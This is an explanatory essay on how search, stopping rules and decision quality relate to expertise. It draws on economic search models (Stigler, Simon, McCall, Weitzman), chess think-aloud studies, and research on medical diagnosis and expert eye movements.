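# How search effort and decision quality change with expertise and cognitive ability

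## Search, stopping and the two meanings of maximizing

Most decisions begin with a search. A buyer compares prices, a doctor considers possible diagnoses, a chess player examines moves, and each has to stop and choose. Economists and psychologists have studied this process since the 1950s, but they still disagree about whether more capable people search more exhaustively or more selectively, and whether their choices come closer to the best available option. People have confused these two questions by using "maximizing" to mean both examining every option and ending up with the best one.

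An example from car shopping shows how the confusion arises. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, listed the prices that 27 Chicago dealers quoted for the same model of Chevrolet in February 1959. They ranged from $2,350 to $2,515, with an average of $2,436 and a standard deviation of $42. If such prices follow a normal curve, these figures imply that a second quotation saves the buyer about $24 on average, a third another $12, a fourth $8 and a fifth less than $6. A buyer who visited all 27 dealers would be sure to find the cheapest car, at $86 below the average, but would have to make a great many visits. A buyer who values the time for one visit at $10 does best to collect three quotations and stop.

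Stigler argued that when dealers keep their places in the price ranking from one period to the next, repeat buyers search most at the beginning and less afterwards. Tourists then pay more than experienced buyers, even if the tourists search as much as is sensible for them. How much experience helps depends on the market. Between February and August 1959, the rank correlation of prices was 0.33 among Chevrolet dealers and zero among Ford dealers, so remembering February's prices would have helped a Chevrolet buyer in August but not a Ford buyer. An experienced Chevrolet buyer would search less in August and pay less because of what they had learned in their earlier search, so a count of August visits alone would not show that searching less leads to better purchases.

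### Amount, effort and quality

The amount of search is the number of options, moves, hypotheses or pieces of information a person examines before deciding, which in this example is the number of dealers. Search effort is the time, attention, money or computation used in examining them. More search does not always take more effort, because a buyer with a telephone can question ten dealers with less effort than a buyer on foot needs for two. Decision quality is separate from both and must be judged by a standard independent of the decision maker's opinion. For the car, that standard is the range of prices in the city. In chess it can be a computer engine's evaluation of the move, in medicine the correct diagnosis, and in forecasting a score that compares the forecast with what happened.

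"Capable" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to expertise or to cognitive ability, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. Expertise is skill in one domain, gained by practice there. Knowing which Chicago dealers are cheap, for example, does not help someone buy coal. A comparison of chess masters with club players is evidence about expertise. Cognitive ability is general reasoning capacity as tests measure it, distinct from knowledge of any domain, so evidence about it comes from comparing high and low scorers on a reasoning test.

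Maximizing can mean exhaustive search, which is examining all or nearly all the options before choosing, or outcome maximization, which is ending up with the best option available, however much one searched. Questionnaires that measure people's tendency to maximize can be about either.

A person can find the best option without examining every option. In Stigler's toy market, half the sellers ask $2 and the other half $3, so half of all buyers find the lowest price at the first shop and cannot improve on it by visiting more. Examining every option can also fail to produce the best choice. It succeeds only if the searcher knows all the options, values each correctly, and can still return to the early ones at the end. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) presents a model in which people misperceive the value of complex options, and an experiment that confirms this effect.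 People who misjudge values in this way can examine every option and still choose the wrong one.

### Satisficing

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed the classic alternative to exhaustive search in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory at the time assumed that a chooser knows the alternatives, attaches a value to every possible outcome and calculates which action leads to the highest value. Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. In his simpler procedure, the chooser sets an aspiration level, which divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then examines alternatives one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. He called this satisficing in a companion article in 1956.

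Simon's example was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. A rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon answered this objection in two ways. First, offers often arrive in sequence, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next and may never get to choose between the two prices. Second, where extra money matters less and less beyond a certain point, dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory approximates the seller's real preferences well enough.

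Simon thought that chess players choose in much this way. A player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, explores the opponent's replies, and tries another move if a reply spoils the plan. The player wants a good move, not necessarily the best one. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, but he examined fewer than 100. This was a rough trial by one person on two positions, but it shows how much smaller a selective search can be than an exhaustive one. He also noted that a player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Here the satisficer has maximized the outcome, since no result is better than a win.

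The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. Some people respond to scarcity by widening the search instead, and Simon called them more persistent. Whether persistence is rational depends on how much time and effort further search would take and what it is likely to find, and Simon's central point was that the chooser generally doesn't know either.

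Because of this ignorance, the environment matters as much as the chooser. Miłkowski (2016) points out in *Models of Environment* that the environment's structure was among the most important factors in Simon's account, and that the 1956 article dealt with it. In *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude that satisficing typically does worse than a calculated optimum under risk, where the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. It can do better than complex strategies where nobody can list the possible outcomes beforehand, or where there are too many options for a person or machine to identify the best. Chess is an example of the second case, with about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games.

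### The optimal stopping rule

A searcher who does know the odds must still decide how long to search. Stigler's answer was to search until the cost of one more quotation equals the expected saving from it. He modelled what Lippman (2016), in *Search and the development of the economics of information*, calls fixed-sample search, in which the buyer decides in advance how many quotations to collect and then takes the lowest. This is wasteful because a buyer who finds an excellent price at the first shop still visits the others.

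McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, worked out the sequential version for a person looking for work. Offers arrive one at a time, at random from a distribution that the searcher knows, and each costs the same amount c to obtain. The best policy then has a simple form: refuse every offer below a critical value r and accept the first one that reaches it. This r is the reservation value, and it is the solution of

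c = E[max(x − r, 0)]

where x is the next offer and E stands for the average over all the offers that might come. On the left is the cost of one more draw. On the right is the expected gain from it for somebody who already holds an offer worth r: the amount by which the new offer exceeds r, counted as zero if it falls short. The higher the offer in hand, the smaller this gain, so each cost has exactly one r. If P is the probability that an offer reaches r, the search takes 1/P draws on average.

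A person holding an offer of exactly r is indifferent between stopping and searching on, so searching on must also be worth r. The expected payoff of the whole search, minus its cost, is therefore r.

An example with invented numbers shows what the rule implies for skill. A novice draws options whose values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and each draw reduces the final payoff by 0.02. The expected gain from one more draw over an option worth r is (1 − r)²/2, which equals 0.02 when r = 0.80. One option in five is at least that good, so the novice examines five on average. Skill might lower the reduction per draw, say to 0.005, or it might improve the options that come up, so that their values lie between 0.8 and 1.

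| Searcher | Range of candidates | Cost per draw | Reservation value r (= net payoff) | Average draws | Average value of chosen option | Total cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Cheaper search only | 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Better candidates only | 0.8 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 2.2 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| Both | 0.8 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.96 | 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.022 |

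All three skilled searchers choose better than the novice, but one examines twice as many options, another fewer than half as many, and the third about the same number. The one who examines twice as many has a lower cost per draw and half the novice's total search cost, so it searches more with less effort. With candidates between 0.75 and 1 and a cost of 0.005 per draw, the average is exactly five draws, as it is for the novice, and the net payoff is 0.95. Finding that experts and novices examine equally many options would therefore not show that they think in the same way or equally hard.

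The same is true of McCall's own example of skill, a training programme that raises every wage a worker might be offered by the same amount. In the equation, the reservation value then rises by that amount and P stays the same, so the trained worker looks at as many offers as before and ends up with a better one. In the illustration, better candidates shorten the search only because their values cluster just below the maximum of 1, so looking further would gain little.

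Longer search can also be a sign of error. McCall showed that people who overestimate the offers available to them search too long. If the novice's options actually run only from 0 to 0.9, but the novice believes they run up to 1 and holds out for 0.80, the search takes nine draws on average and nets 0.67. With the correct belief, it would take 4.7 draws on average and net 0.71.

At the novice's cost of 0.02 per option, someone who examines all twenty options in a pool finds the best one, worth 0.95 on average, but the total search cost of 0.40 leaves a net 0.55. The stopping rule yields a net of about 0.80 from the same pool, though it usually misses the best option. Which strategy counts as maximizing depends on whether search costs are included. When the stakes are high and search costs are low, the costs hardly matter, and exhaustive search may be sensible.

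### Which option to examine first

McCall's offers all come from one distribution, so the searcher has no reason to look at one before another. Real options differ, and people often know something about them in advance. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this more general problem. It treats each option as a closed box with its own cost of opening and its own odds of a reward. Each box has a reservation value that depends only on that box. The searcher should open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and stop as soon as the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

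The resulting order can look odd. Weitzman imagined a firm that could develop two technologies but would use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves the firm either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the firm should begin with omega, because it can stop if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if omega fails. The advantage is small, with an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9 for beginning with alpha. The best option to examine first can therefore be one that is unlikely to be the final choice, and an observer who judged a searcher by the first option examined could easily mistake good judgment for bad.

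Weitzman acknowledged that many of his assumptions are unrealistic. The rewards are independent, so opening one box gives no information about the others. The searcher cannot examine several boxes at once or take a box without opening it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped this last restriction and found that both the order of inspection and the stopping point can change. Her model is closer to the case of an expert who acts on the first idea without checking it.

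### Aspiration levels and reservation values in practice

Simon's aspiration level and McCall's reservation value both lead a searcher to take the first option above a threshold, but they differ in how that threshold is set. In the appendix to his 1955 article, Simon derived the best acceptance price for a house seller, which on any given day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting and setting later prices optimally. He noted that the seller would need virtually complete information about future offers to compute it. A real seller, he supposed, starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. So we can't tell from the stopping alone whether a person who takes the first acceptable option is using a shortcut or following the optimal rule exactly.

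Laboratory evidence suggests that people stop in roughly this way. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, ran a choice experiment in which most subjects searched sequentially and stopped on reaching a reservation level. That level shifted systematically with the choice environment, as one would expect if people have some sense of what they gain and lose by searching further. The fit with the optimal rule is imperfect. Standard models of job search imply a constant reservation wage, but Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, point to strong evidence that it falls as search continues. This is closer to Simon's account, in which people lower their aspirations when they fail to meet them.

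Even skilled people seem to satisfice rather than maximize. Salant and Spenkuch tested their satisficing model on hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players, and its predictions held where they conflicted with those of maximizing models. Expertise could still raise the standard at which players stop searching, improve the moves that occur to them, or make each move easier to examine.

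Researchers disagree about which of these changes matters most. On the recognition view, which goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's records of chess players thinking aloud, practice brings good options to an expert's mind early, leaving little to search for. On the search view, stronger decision makers choose better because they examine more and look further ahead, which takes them less effort because of their skill. On the allocation view, capable people stand out by continuing to think when more thought is likely to improve the decision and stopping early when it is not. On the simple-heuristics view, people seldom know the odds well enough to calculate whether more thought would help, and a simple rule that ignores much of the available information can then give better decisions than a fuller analysis.

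## The recognition view in chess

On the recognition view, a chess master's good first ideas come from recognizing familiar patterns on the board. Years of play and study have taught the master which moves tend to work in each pattern. De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, compared the master to a shoemaker who looks at a worn-out shoe and knows at once which methods and materials the repair needs. Herbert Simon and his colleagues made the view more precise. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) summarizes their version as holding that recognition typically cuts the search to fewer than 100 positions and that the amount of search does not differ critically between skill levels.

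The British grandmaster David Norwood, quoted in Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology*, thinks that grandmasters often consider fewer alternatives than weaker players do. The evidence that grandmasters examine few moves is much stronger than the evidence that they examine fewer than weaker players do.

### De Groot's think-aloud study

The evidence begins with experiments that de Groot ran between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player. He published them in Dutch in 1946 and in English in 1965. His 22 subjects were six grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe; four masters; two Dutch women's champions; five strong Amsterdam players, whom he equated with American "experts"; and five weaker club players. He tested some of them on the ships that took players to and from a 1939 tournament in Buenos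 Aires.

Each player studied an unfamiliar position from a real game, then chose and played a move, thinking aloud while de Groot took notes. From the notes he counted how many different first moves the player considered, how many moves they mentioned in all, and how far ahead their longest line ran. Players measure this depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side.

Nineteen subjects saw position A, in which White can win by exchanging a bishop for a knight. The full winning line is long, but a player can choose the exchange without working it all out. The difficulty for most of the weaker players was seriously considering a move that gives up a strong attacking bishop, and many never mentioned it.

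De Groot expected masters to choose better moves and calculate deeper, but only the first expectation held. He compared five grandmasters with five experts on position A. The grandmasters' longest lines averaged 6.8 plies and the experts' 6.6. Four of the five grandmasters chose the winning exchange, and none of the experts did. The grandmasters also differed widely in how many possible moves they mentioned. Euwe mentioned 76 and Alekhine 20, and both found the best move.

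These figures come from ten people and one position, and the psychologist Dennis Holding later objected that so small a sample could easily miss a real difference in search. In 1986, Gobet gave position A to 48 Swiss players and tape-recorded them, with a limit of 30 minutes. He sorted them into four equal groups by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength used to calculate the expected result between two players. The masters averaged 2317, and the weakest group, class B, averaged 1699. He scored each chosen move from 0 for a losing move to 5 for the winning one. The first two columns below give the averages for de Groot's players, and the other four give the averages for the Swiss players.

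| Average per player | Grandmasters (5) | Experts (5) | Swiss masters (12) | Swiss experts (12) | Swiss class A (12) | Swiss class B (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Thinking time, minutes | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Positions examined | 35 | 31 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
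| Longest line, plies | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Average line, plies | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

In the Swiss sample, average search depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 Elo points, but the groups did not differ reliably in the number of positions examined or in the longest line. The masters considered the fewest first moves, though only their difference from class A was statistically significant. They also took about one minute to familiarize themselves with the position before they began to search, compared with about four minutes for class B. Norwood's claim that the strongest players consider fewer alternatives fits this sample but not de Groot's, in which the grandmasters considered slightly more first moves than the experts.

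Gobet also found that players' ratings explained 29 per cent of the variation in move quality, and 18 per cent after he controlled for search depth and the number of positions examined. Strong players therefore have some advantage that these measures of search do not capture. It may be recognition or more careful judgment of the positions they reach, but the experiment measured neither directly.

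Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in Complex Decision Making*, repeated the think-aloud procedure with 22 players and two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched more quickly, and so with less effort per position, than the experts and class A players. Connors and colleagues still concluded that the findings supported de Groot overall.

### From a pattern to a candidate move

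In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed a way that recognition might produce a move. In their account, players store chunks in long-term memory through practice. Chunks are familiar configurations of pieces related by type, colour or role, such as an attacker and a defender. An early estimate was that an expert knows 50,000 to 100,000 chunks, and *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) cites a later estimate of about 300,000.

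A player looks at part of the board, and a group of pieces there matches a chunk stored in memory. The match gives access to what the player has learned about that configuration, including moves that often work in it, and one of these moves comes to mind as a candidate. The player then imagines making the move, and patterns in the resulting position suggest the opponent's reply and the move after that.

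In position A, for example, only a knight defends Black's bishop, and White can capture that knight. A player who has often won games by removing a defender would think of the capture almost at once. A player who doesn't know the pattern would have to find the move by going through the alternatives, and might dismiss it because White gives up a good bishop.

The original theory assumed that even an expert needs about eight seconds to store a new chunk, but experts are faster than that in experiments. Fernand Gobet and Simon therefore added templates in 1996. A template is a larger pattern with slots that the player can quickly fill with details of the current position, such as where a particular piece stands. It is also linked in memory to plans, to a judgment of who is better off, and to other templates. In Gobet's example, a position that arises 20 moves into a particular opening is linked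 to a type of endgame that often follows from it. A player with that link can think about the endgame without calculating every move on the way.

Templates can increase search by supplying moves, which makes it easier to look further, or reduce it by supplying a judgment of the position, which lets the player stop sooner. Easier search and better candidates had similarly opposite effects in the stopping example. One class A player in the Swiss sample followed a line for 23 plies, further than any master. Gobet suspects that the player could not judge the positions along the way and had to continue until he reached a very simple endgame.

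Gobet suggests that players learn moves first and judgments later, so search increases with skill up to a point and then declines. He cites an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which masters rated around 2200 examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23. The Swiss masters showed no such decline, and Gobet's explanation is that they were not strong enough. An account that allows for both more and less search is hard to test by counting positions, so the order in which moves come to mind is a better test.

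### First moves and fast games

If recognition supplies good candidates, the first move a strong player thinks of should tend to be better than the later ones. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) was among the first studies of how skilled players generate moves. *When Do Expert Decision Makers Trust Their Intuition?* (Medvegy and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 players, from club level to grandmaster, on four positions. The players made a quick choice, listed further moves worth considering, and then picked the best. They averaged about three moves and often returned to the first. Move quality fell from the first move to the second and again to the third.

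Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, used the same positions with 92 players who were weaker on average. Among the lower-rated players, the first move was not clearly better than the later ones. The recognition view predicts this, since weaker players have fewer patterns to draw on. But the players' quick choices were no worse than their considered ones, so further thought helped them little on these positions, even where recognition was unreliable. Four positions are weak support for a general conclusion, and one of them had six good moves, which makes it harder for a good first move to stand out.

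Fast play also tests the recognition view, because a player with little time can still recognize patterns but has less time to search. Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, played four to eight members of a national team at once and had to divide his time between the boards. They judged that his play suffered only a little. Gobet cites this and a comparison of speed chess with normal games as evidence that search is not the key to chess skill.

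The inference is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was an exceptional player and a short time limit does not eliminate search. If the strongest players also search fastest, as Connors, Burns and Campitelli found, they can search more in the same few seconds. Good fast play could then reflect quick calculation as well as recognition.

### Memory for positions

Much of the evidence for chunks comes from memory experiments. In 1944 de Groot showed four people, one from each level of skill, positions from little-known master games for between 2 and 15 seconds and asked them to reproduce them. Euwe averaged 93 per cent over 14 positions, and de Groot, who stood in for the masters, averaged 91 per cent. An expert scored 70 per cent and a weaker player 53 per cent, although both had slightly longer to look at some positions. Chase and Simon later found that stronger players lost their advantage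 when the pieces were placed at random, which suggested that they remember chess patterns well rather than having better memories in general.

Gobet and Simon (1996), however, list several studies in which stronger players also recalled random positions better, including one in which the experimenter dictated the position at two or four seconds per piece. Reingold and Sheridan describe the advantage on random boards as very small and think it probably arises because familiar configurations occasionally turn up by chance.

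A more basic objection is that good recall may be a by-product of skill. Someone who has played for years will remember positions well even if that memory plays no part in choosing moves. In one sample of 25 players that Gobet cites, ratings explained 72 per cent of the variation in recall, but a strong correlation is to be expected whether memory for patterns causes skill or only accompanies it.

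Tasks that require no recall are more informative. Reingold and Sheridan had 18 experts and 24 novices look for a double check among six miniature boards, each with a king and two possible attackers. Players could see the pieces only on the board they were looking at. The experts were much faster than the novices when the pieces appeared as the usual symbols, but their advantage shrank substantially when letters replaced the symbols. The letters conveyed the same chess problems, so if the experts had simply reasoned faster about attacks, their advantage should have stayed about the same. Other studies in their review link perception more closely to the choice of a move by showing that experts find the relevant parts of the board sooner when they have to pick one.

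Pattern knowledge is therefore unlikely to be only a by-product, though faster perception does not prove that a recognized pattern supplies the chosen move. Another of Saariluoma's experiments, which Gobet describes, is stronger evidence that it does. In positions with two ways to force checkmate, masters usually chose a familiar sequence over a shorter one. A player who compared both lines by calculation alone would have no reason to prefer the longer one. Both sequences win, so the choice did not affect the result, but the same habit could be harmful in a position where only the unfamiliar move works.

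### What players leave unsaid

Search counts based on spoken reports include only what players say, and de Groot acknowledged that players leave out a lot. Some steps never reach awareness, others pass too quickly to report or are not in words, and players sometimes don't mention an idea once they notice a mistake in it. Most of his subjects also felt that talking slowed their thinking. Euwe felt that his reports fairly represented his thinking in real games, while the grandmaster Salo Flohr struggled to talk and kept falling silent. Alekhine spoke easily but gave little more than a summary.

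If the strongest players leave more of their thinking unspoken than others do, the similarity between grandmasters and experts could partly be an artefact of the method. Gobet's tape recordings gave averages close to those from de Groot's handwritten notes, which suggests that the notes were not the main problem, but tape recordings also miss silent thought. A fuller count would not necessarily support the search view. On the template account, a player can run through several plies of a stored sequence with little conscious search, so a move missing from the record may have been recognized rather than calculated. Eye movements and quick first choices are useful evidence partly because they do not depend on players describing their thoughts.

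The grandmasters may also have searched less than they would in a tournament. According to de Groot, they did not find the task challenging enough and seldom concentrated fully for more than five to ten minutes. Alekhine ended one session by naming the move he would play if he were short of time. De Groot took this to mean that Alekhine would have analyzed the position much further in a serious game.

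## Expert diagnosis: early hypotheses and selective data gathering

The recognition view predicts much the same for doctors as for chess masters. An experienced doctor should think of the right diagnosis early and need little further information to confirm it. Search here includes both the diagnoses a doctor considers and the findings the doctor collects from questions, physical examination and tests.

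### Two ways to reach a diagnosis

Suppose a 60-year-old smoker arrives at a hospital with a crushing pain behind his breastbone that began an hour ago. A doctor who uses hypothetico-deductive reasoning first lists a few conditions that could cause such pain, perhaps a heart attack, a tear in the wall of the aorta and a blood clot in the lung, and then works out what to expect from each. Pain from a heart attack often spreads to the left arm or jaw. Pain from a torn aorta tends to be worst at the start and may spread to the back. A clot in the lung often causes pain that sharpens with each breath.

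The doctor asks about these differences. The man replies that the pain built up over several minutes, runs down his left arm and does not change when he breathes in. His answers make a heart attack more likely and the other two conditions less likely. The doctor orders an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If the result fits a heart attack, the doctor can stop searching. Otherwise, the doctor revises the list and tests again.

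A doctor who uses pattern recognition sees the same man, sweating and pressing a fist to his chest, and thinks of a heart attack before asking anything, because the man resembles earlier patients who had one. The doctor may order the ECG at once. This search is much shorter but riskier, since a torn aorta can look similar. Doctors can combine the two methods, using recognition to form the first hypothesis and deliberate questions to test it.

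### The Michigan State and McMaster studies

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada began observing doctors and students with standardized patients, people trained to portray a medical case. The Michigan State participants thought aloud as they worked. Those at McMaster watched a videotape of the consultation afterwards and explained what they had been thinking. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka published the Michigan State research in 1978 as *Medical Problem Solving*.

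People at every level of training used roughly the same hypothetico-deductive method. They formed several hypotheses within a few minutes, then gathered information to confirm or exclude them. Researchers at the time had assumed that expert doctors were more accurate because they used a better method, such as a more thorough search or a longer list of hypotheses. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), a review by one of the McMaster researchers, sums up the experts' advantage as "not more, not quicker, but better hypotheses".

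The Michigan State group also compared excellent physicians with average ones. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1996) report in *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* that the two groups did not differ on measures including how soon they formed their first hypothesis, how many hypotheses they formed in total and held in mind at once, and how many important findings they uncovered. Average physicians are already skilled, however, so this comparison was less likely to reveal a difference than one between physicians and students.

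In 1982, Barrows, Norman, Neufeld and Feightner reported that doctors almost always settled on the correct diagnosis if it was among their first few hypotheses, but missed it in about six cases out of seven if it was not. Part of this gap must come from differences between cases, because an unusual illness is less likely to come to mind early and harder to identify later. Still, doctors who started without the correct diagnosis seldom found it by gathering more information.

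### Success from one case to the next

The same research showed that a person who diagnosed one case correctly was only slightly more likely than others to succeed on the next. According to Norman, correlations between cases were typically 0.1 to 0.3, so performance on one case accounted for 1 to 9 per cent of the variation on another. Elstein named this finding content specificity.

Content specificity, the finding that a doctor's performance on one case poorly predicts performance on another, counts against the idea that diagnosis depends mainly on a general skill at searching. A doctor with such a skill would use it on every case, so doctors who diagnose chest pain well should also tend to diagnose joint pain well. If success depends on knowledge of the particular disease, a doctor can do well on one and badly on the other.

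Some doctors could be consistently better than others over many cases, because they know about more diseases, reason better or both, even if performance on one case correlates only weakly with performance on another. By the standard formula for the reliability of a longer test, an average correlation of 0.2 between cases would give a score based on 20 cases a reliability of about 0.83. This is why Norman recommends assessing doctors on many short problems instead of examining their reasoning on a few.

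### Scripts, encapsulated knowledge and stored examples

These results led researchers to ask how experts organize what they know. One proposal is the illness script, a mental outline of how a disease usually develops and appears in a patient. Custers and colleagues divide it into three parts. The enabling conditions are facts about the patient that make the disease more or less likely, such as age, occupation and medical history. The fault is what has gone wrong in the body. The consequences are the resulting complaints and signs. In a script for a heart attack, smoking is an enabling condition, a blocked artery is the fault, and chest pain is a consequence.

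Enabling conditions, the background facts about a patient, are useful early in a consultation because a doctor often knows them before asking any questions. In a 1988 study by Hobus and colleagues, which Custers and colleagues describe, adding these facts to the patient's complaint raised the diagnostic accuracy of recent graduates by about 37 per cent and that of experienced family doctors by about 75 per cent.

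Custers and colleagues tested the script theory by timing 30 final-year students and 30 family doctors as they read short cases on a computer. The students took about 14 per cent longer per word, and both groups read typical cases faster than unusual ones. The theory also predicted that a typical background would speed up the doctors' reading but not the students'. The main test did not support this prediction. A further analysis suggested that doctors read typical symptoms especially fast after a typical background, but the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Because the experimenter named a disease before each case, the experiment tested how people compare a patient with a script, not how the right script comes to mind.

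Encapsulated knowledge is detailed knowledge that an expert has condensed into a simpler clinical idea and no longer needs to go through step by step. Henk Schmidt and his colleagues proposed it to explain two surprising results. Expert doctors mention less basic science than relative novices when they explain a case, and they usually remember no more of the patient's data. Chess masters, by contrast, remember positions far better than weaker players do. Norman compares the expert doctor in the first result to a person who has memorized 14 × 14 and does not need the rules of multiplication. He suggests that the second result arises because a doctor gains little from remembering every finding, while a chess player has to keep track of every piece.

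Experts also store memories of individual patients, and experiments on these memories provide the most direct evidence that recognition affects diagnosis. Norman describes one in which residents, who are doctors in specialist training, first studied a series of ECGs with brief patient descriptions. Some saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, while others saw the same condition in an 80-year-old woman. All of them later saw an ambiguous ECG from a 55-year-old banker with a different heart problem. Accuracy was 46 per cent when the description did not match the earlier heart attack case and 23 per cent when it did. The patient's occupation had no bearing on the diagnosis, so the resemblance must have misled them. In skin disease, where similar appearance is often a good clue, resemblance to an earlier case improved residents' accuracy by about 40 per cent.

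### Internists, residents and students on the same cases

Nendaz, Gut and colleagues (2006), in *Beyond Clinical Experience*, measured the amount and quality of search. Six experienced internists (specialists in internal medicine), six residents and six senior medical students each saw the same seven standardized patients, with complaints such as cough, headache and weight loss. After each consultation, the participants listened to a recording of it and explained why they had asked each question.

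| Average per consultation | Internists | Residents | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 81% | 45% | 36% |
| Duration, minutes | 15.2 | 19.0 | 21.4 |
| Different findings collected | 61 | 77 | 73 |
| Hypotheses evaluated | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Findings collected before first considering the final diagnosis | 9.8 | 24 | 23 |

The internists were far more accurate and took less time. They collected somewhat fewer findings and evaluated slightly fewer hypotheses, but neither difference was statistically significant. They did, however, think of their final diagnosis much earlier, after about 10 findings compared with 23 or 24 for the others. Their questions and hypotheses also scored higher for relevance, but this is weaker evidence because Nendaz and colleagues defined relevance by what the experts who reached the correct diagnosis had in common.

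They then looked for features of a consultation that predicted a correct diagnosis among people with the same level of experience. The odds of a correct diagnosis (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 24.35 times as high when people considered that diagnosis within the first 10 questions. An odds ratio of that size would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to 86 per cent. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.66 to 222.5. At the lower end, the same 20 per cent chance would rise only to 40 per cent.

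The odds ratio of 1.08 for the number of hypotheses applies to each additional hypothesis, so ten more would roughly double the odds of success. The much larger ratio of 24.35 instead compares people who considered the right diagnosis early with people who did not. Nendaz and colleagues conclude that a wider range of hypotheses especially helps less experienced doctors, who are less likely to start with the right one. In the model that included all the measures, considering the most relevant hypotheses remained a significant predictor, but the number of hypotheses did not.

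### Reasoning strategies and accuracy

Coderre and colleagues (2003) compared the strategies that experts and novices used on the same clinical problems. Participants used hypothetico-deductive reasoning, pattern recognition, or scheme-inductive reasoning, in which the doctor follows a decision tree from the complaint down to specific diseases. Norman reports that success was about ten times greater with pattern recognition than with hypothetico-deductive reasoning, and about five times greater with scheme-inductive reasoning. Expertise and the type of complaint also independently predicted success.

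These ratios do not show that a doctor would become more accurate by switching to pattern recognition. Participants chose their own strategies, and people are more likely to recognize a pattern when they already know the disease well. Someone who recognizes no pattern has to test hypotheses instead, and is more likely to fail whatever the method.

Experiments that assign a strategy find much smaller effects. In one that Norman describes, medical students learned to diagnose skin diseases, and the experimenters then told some to rely on pattern recognition and others to identify the features carefully before deciding. The two groups were equally accurate. In a later experiment, students who started with pattern recognition and then checked the features systematically were about 10 per cent more accurate. Students reading ECGs also did best when they combined methods, starting from a possible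 diagnosis and looking for evidence, then reasoning from the evidence back to a diagnosis. These experiments tested students, so they don't show whether telling practising doctors to slow down helps them.

### Where experts look

Eye-tracking shows which parts of an image people examine by recording fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) combined eye-tracking results from 819 experts and 893 novices in fields including sport, medicine and transport.

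Experts and novices made almost the same number of fixations overall (the correlation between expertise and fixations was −0.04). But experts looked more often at the relevant parts of an image (0.53), reached them sooner, and looked less often at the irrelevant parts (−0.31). This resembles the early findings on hypotheses, in which experts chose better hypotheses without considering more of them. The number of fixations varied a lot around the overall average. Experts made fewer fixations than novices on still images (−0.22) and slightly more on moving ones (0.05). The correlation for irrelevant parts comes from only three samples, with 65 people in total.

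Two explanations of this advantage differ on how much experts search. According to the information-reduction hypothesis, experts learn to ignore irrelevant information, so they examine less. According to the holistic model, they take in more of the image at each glance, including areas they are not looking at directly. A radiologist with a wider visual span might examine the whole X-ray in a few fixations, and so search more with less effort.

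*The Relationship Between Gaze Behavior, Expertise, and Performance* (Brams, Ziv and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 studies and concluded that selective attention explains expertise best in most fields, but that a wider visual span explains it better in medicine. The medical evidence is mixed. About half the studies that measured attention to relevant areas found that experts looked at them more, and the other half found the opposite or inconsistent results. In five of six studies, experts looked at the relevant area sooner, as expected if they had already noticed it in their peripheral vision. A wider span should also lead to longer jumps between fixations, but only one of six studies found longer jumps, and three found shorter ones.

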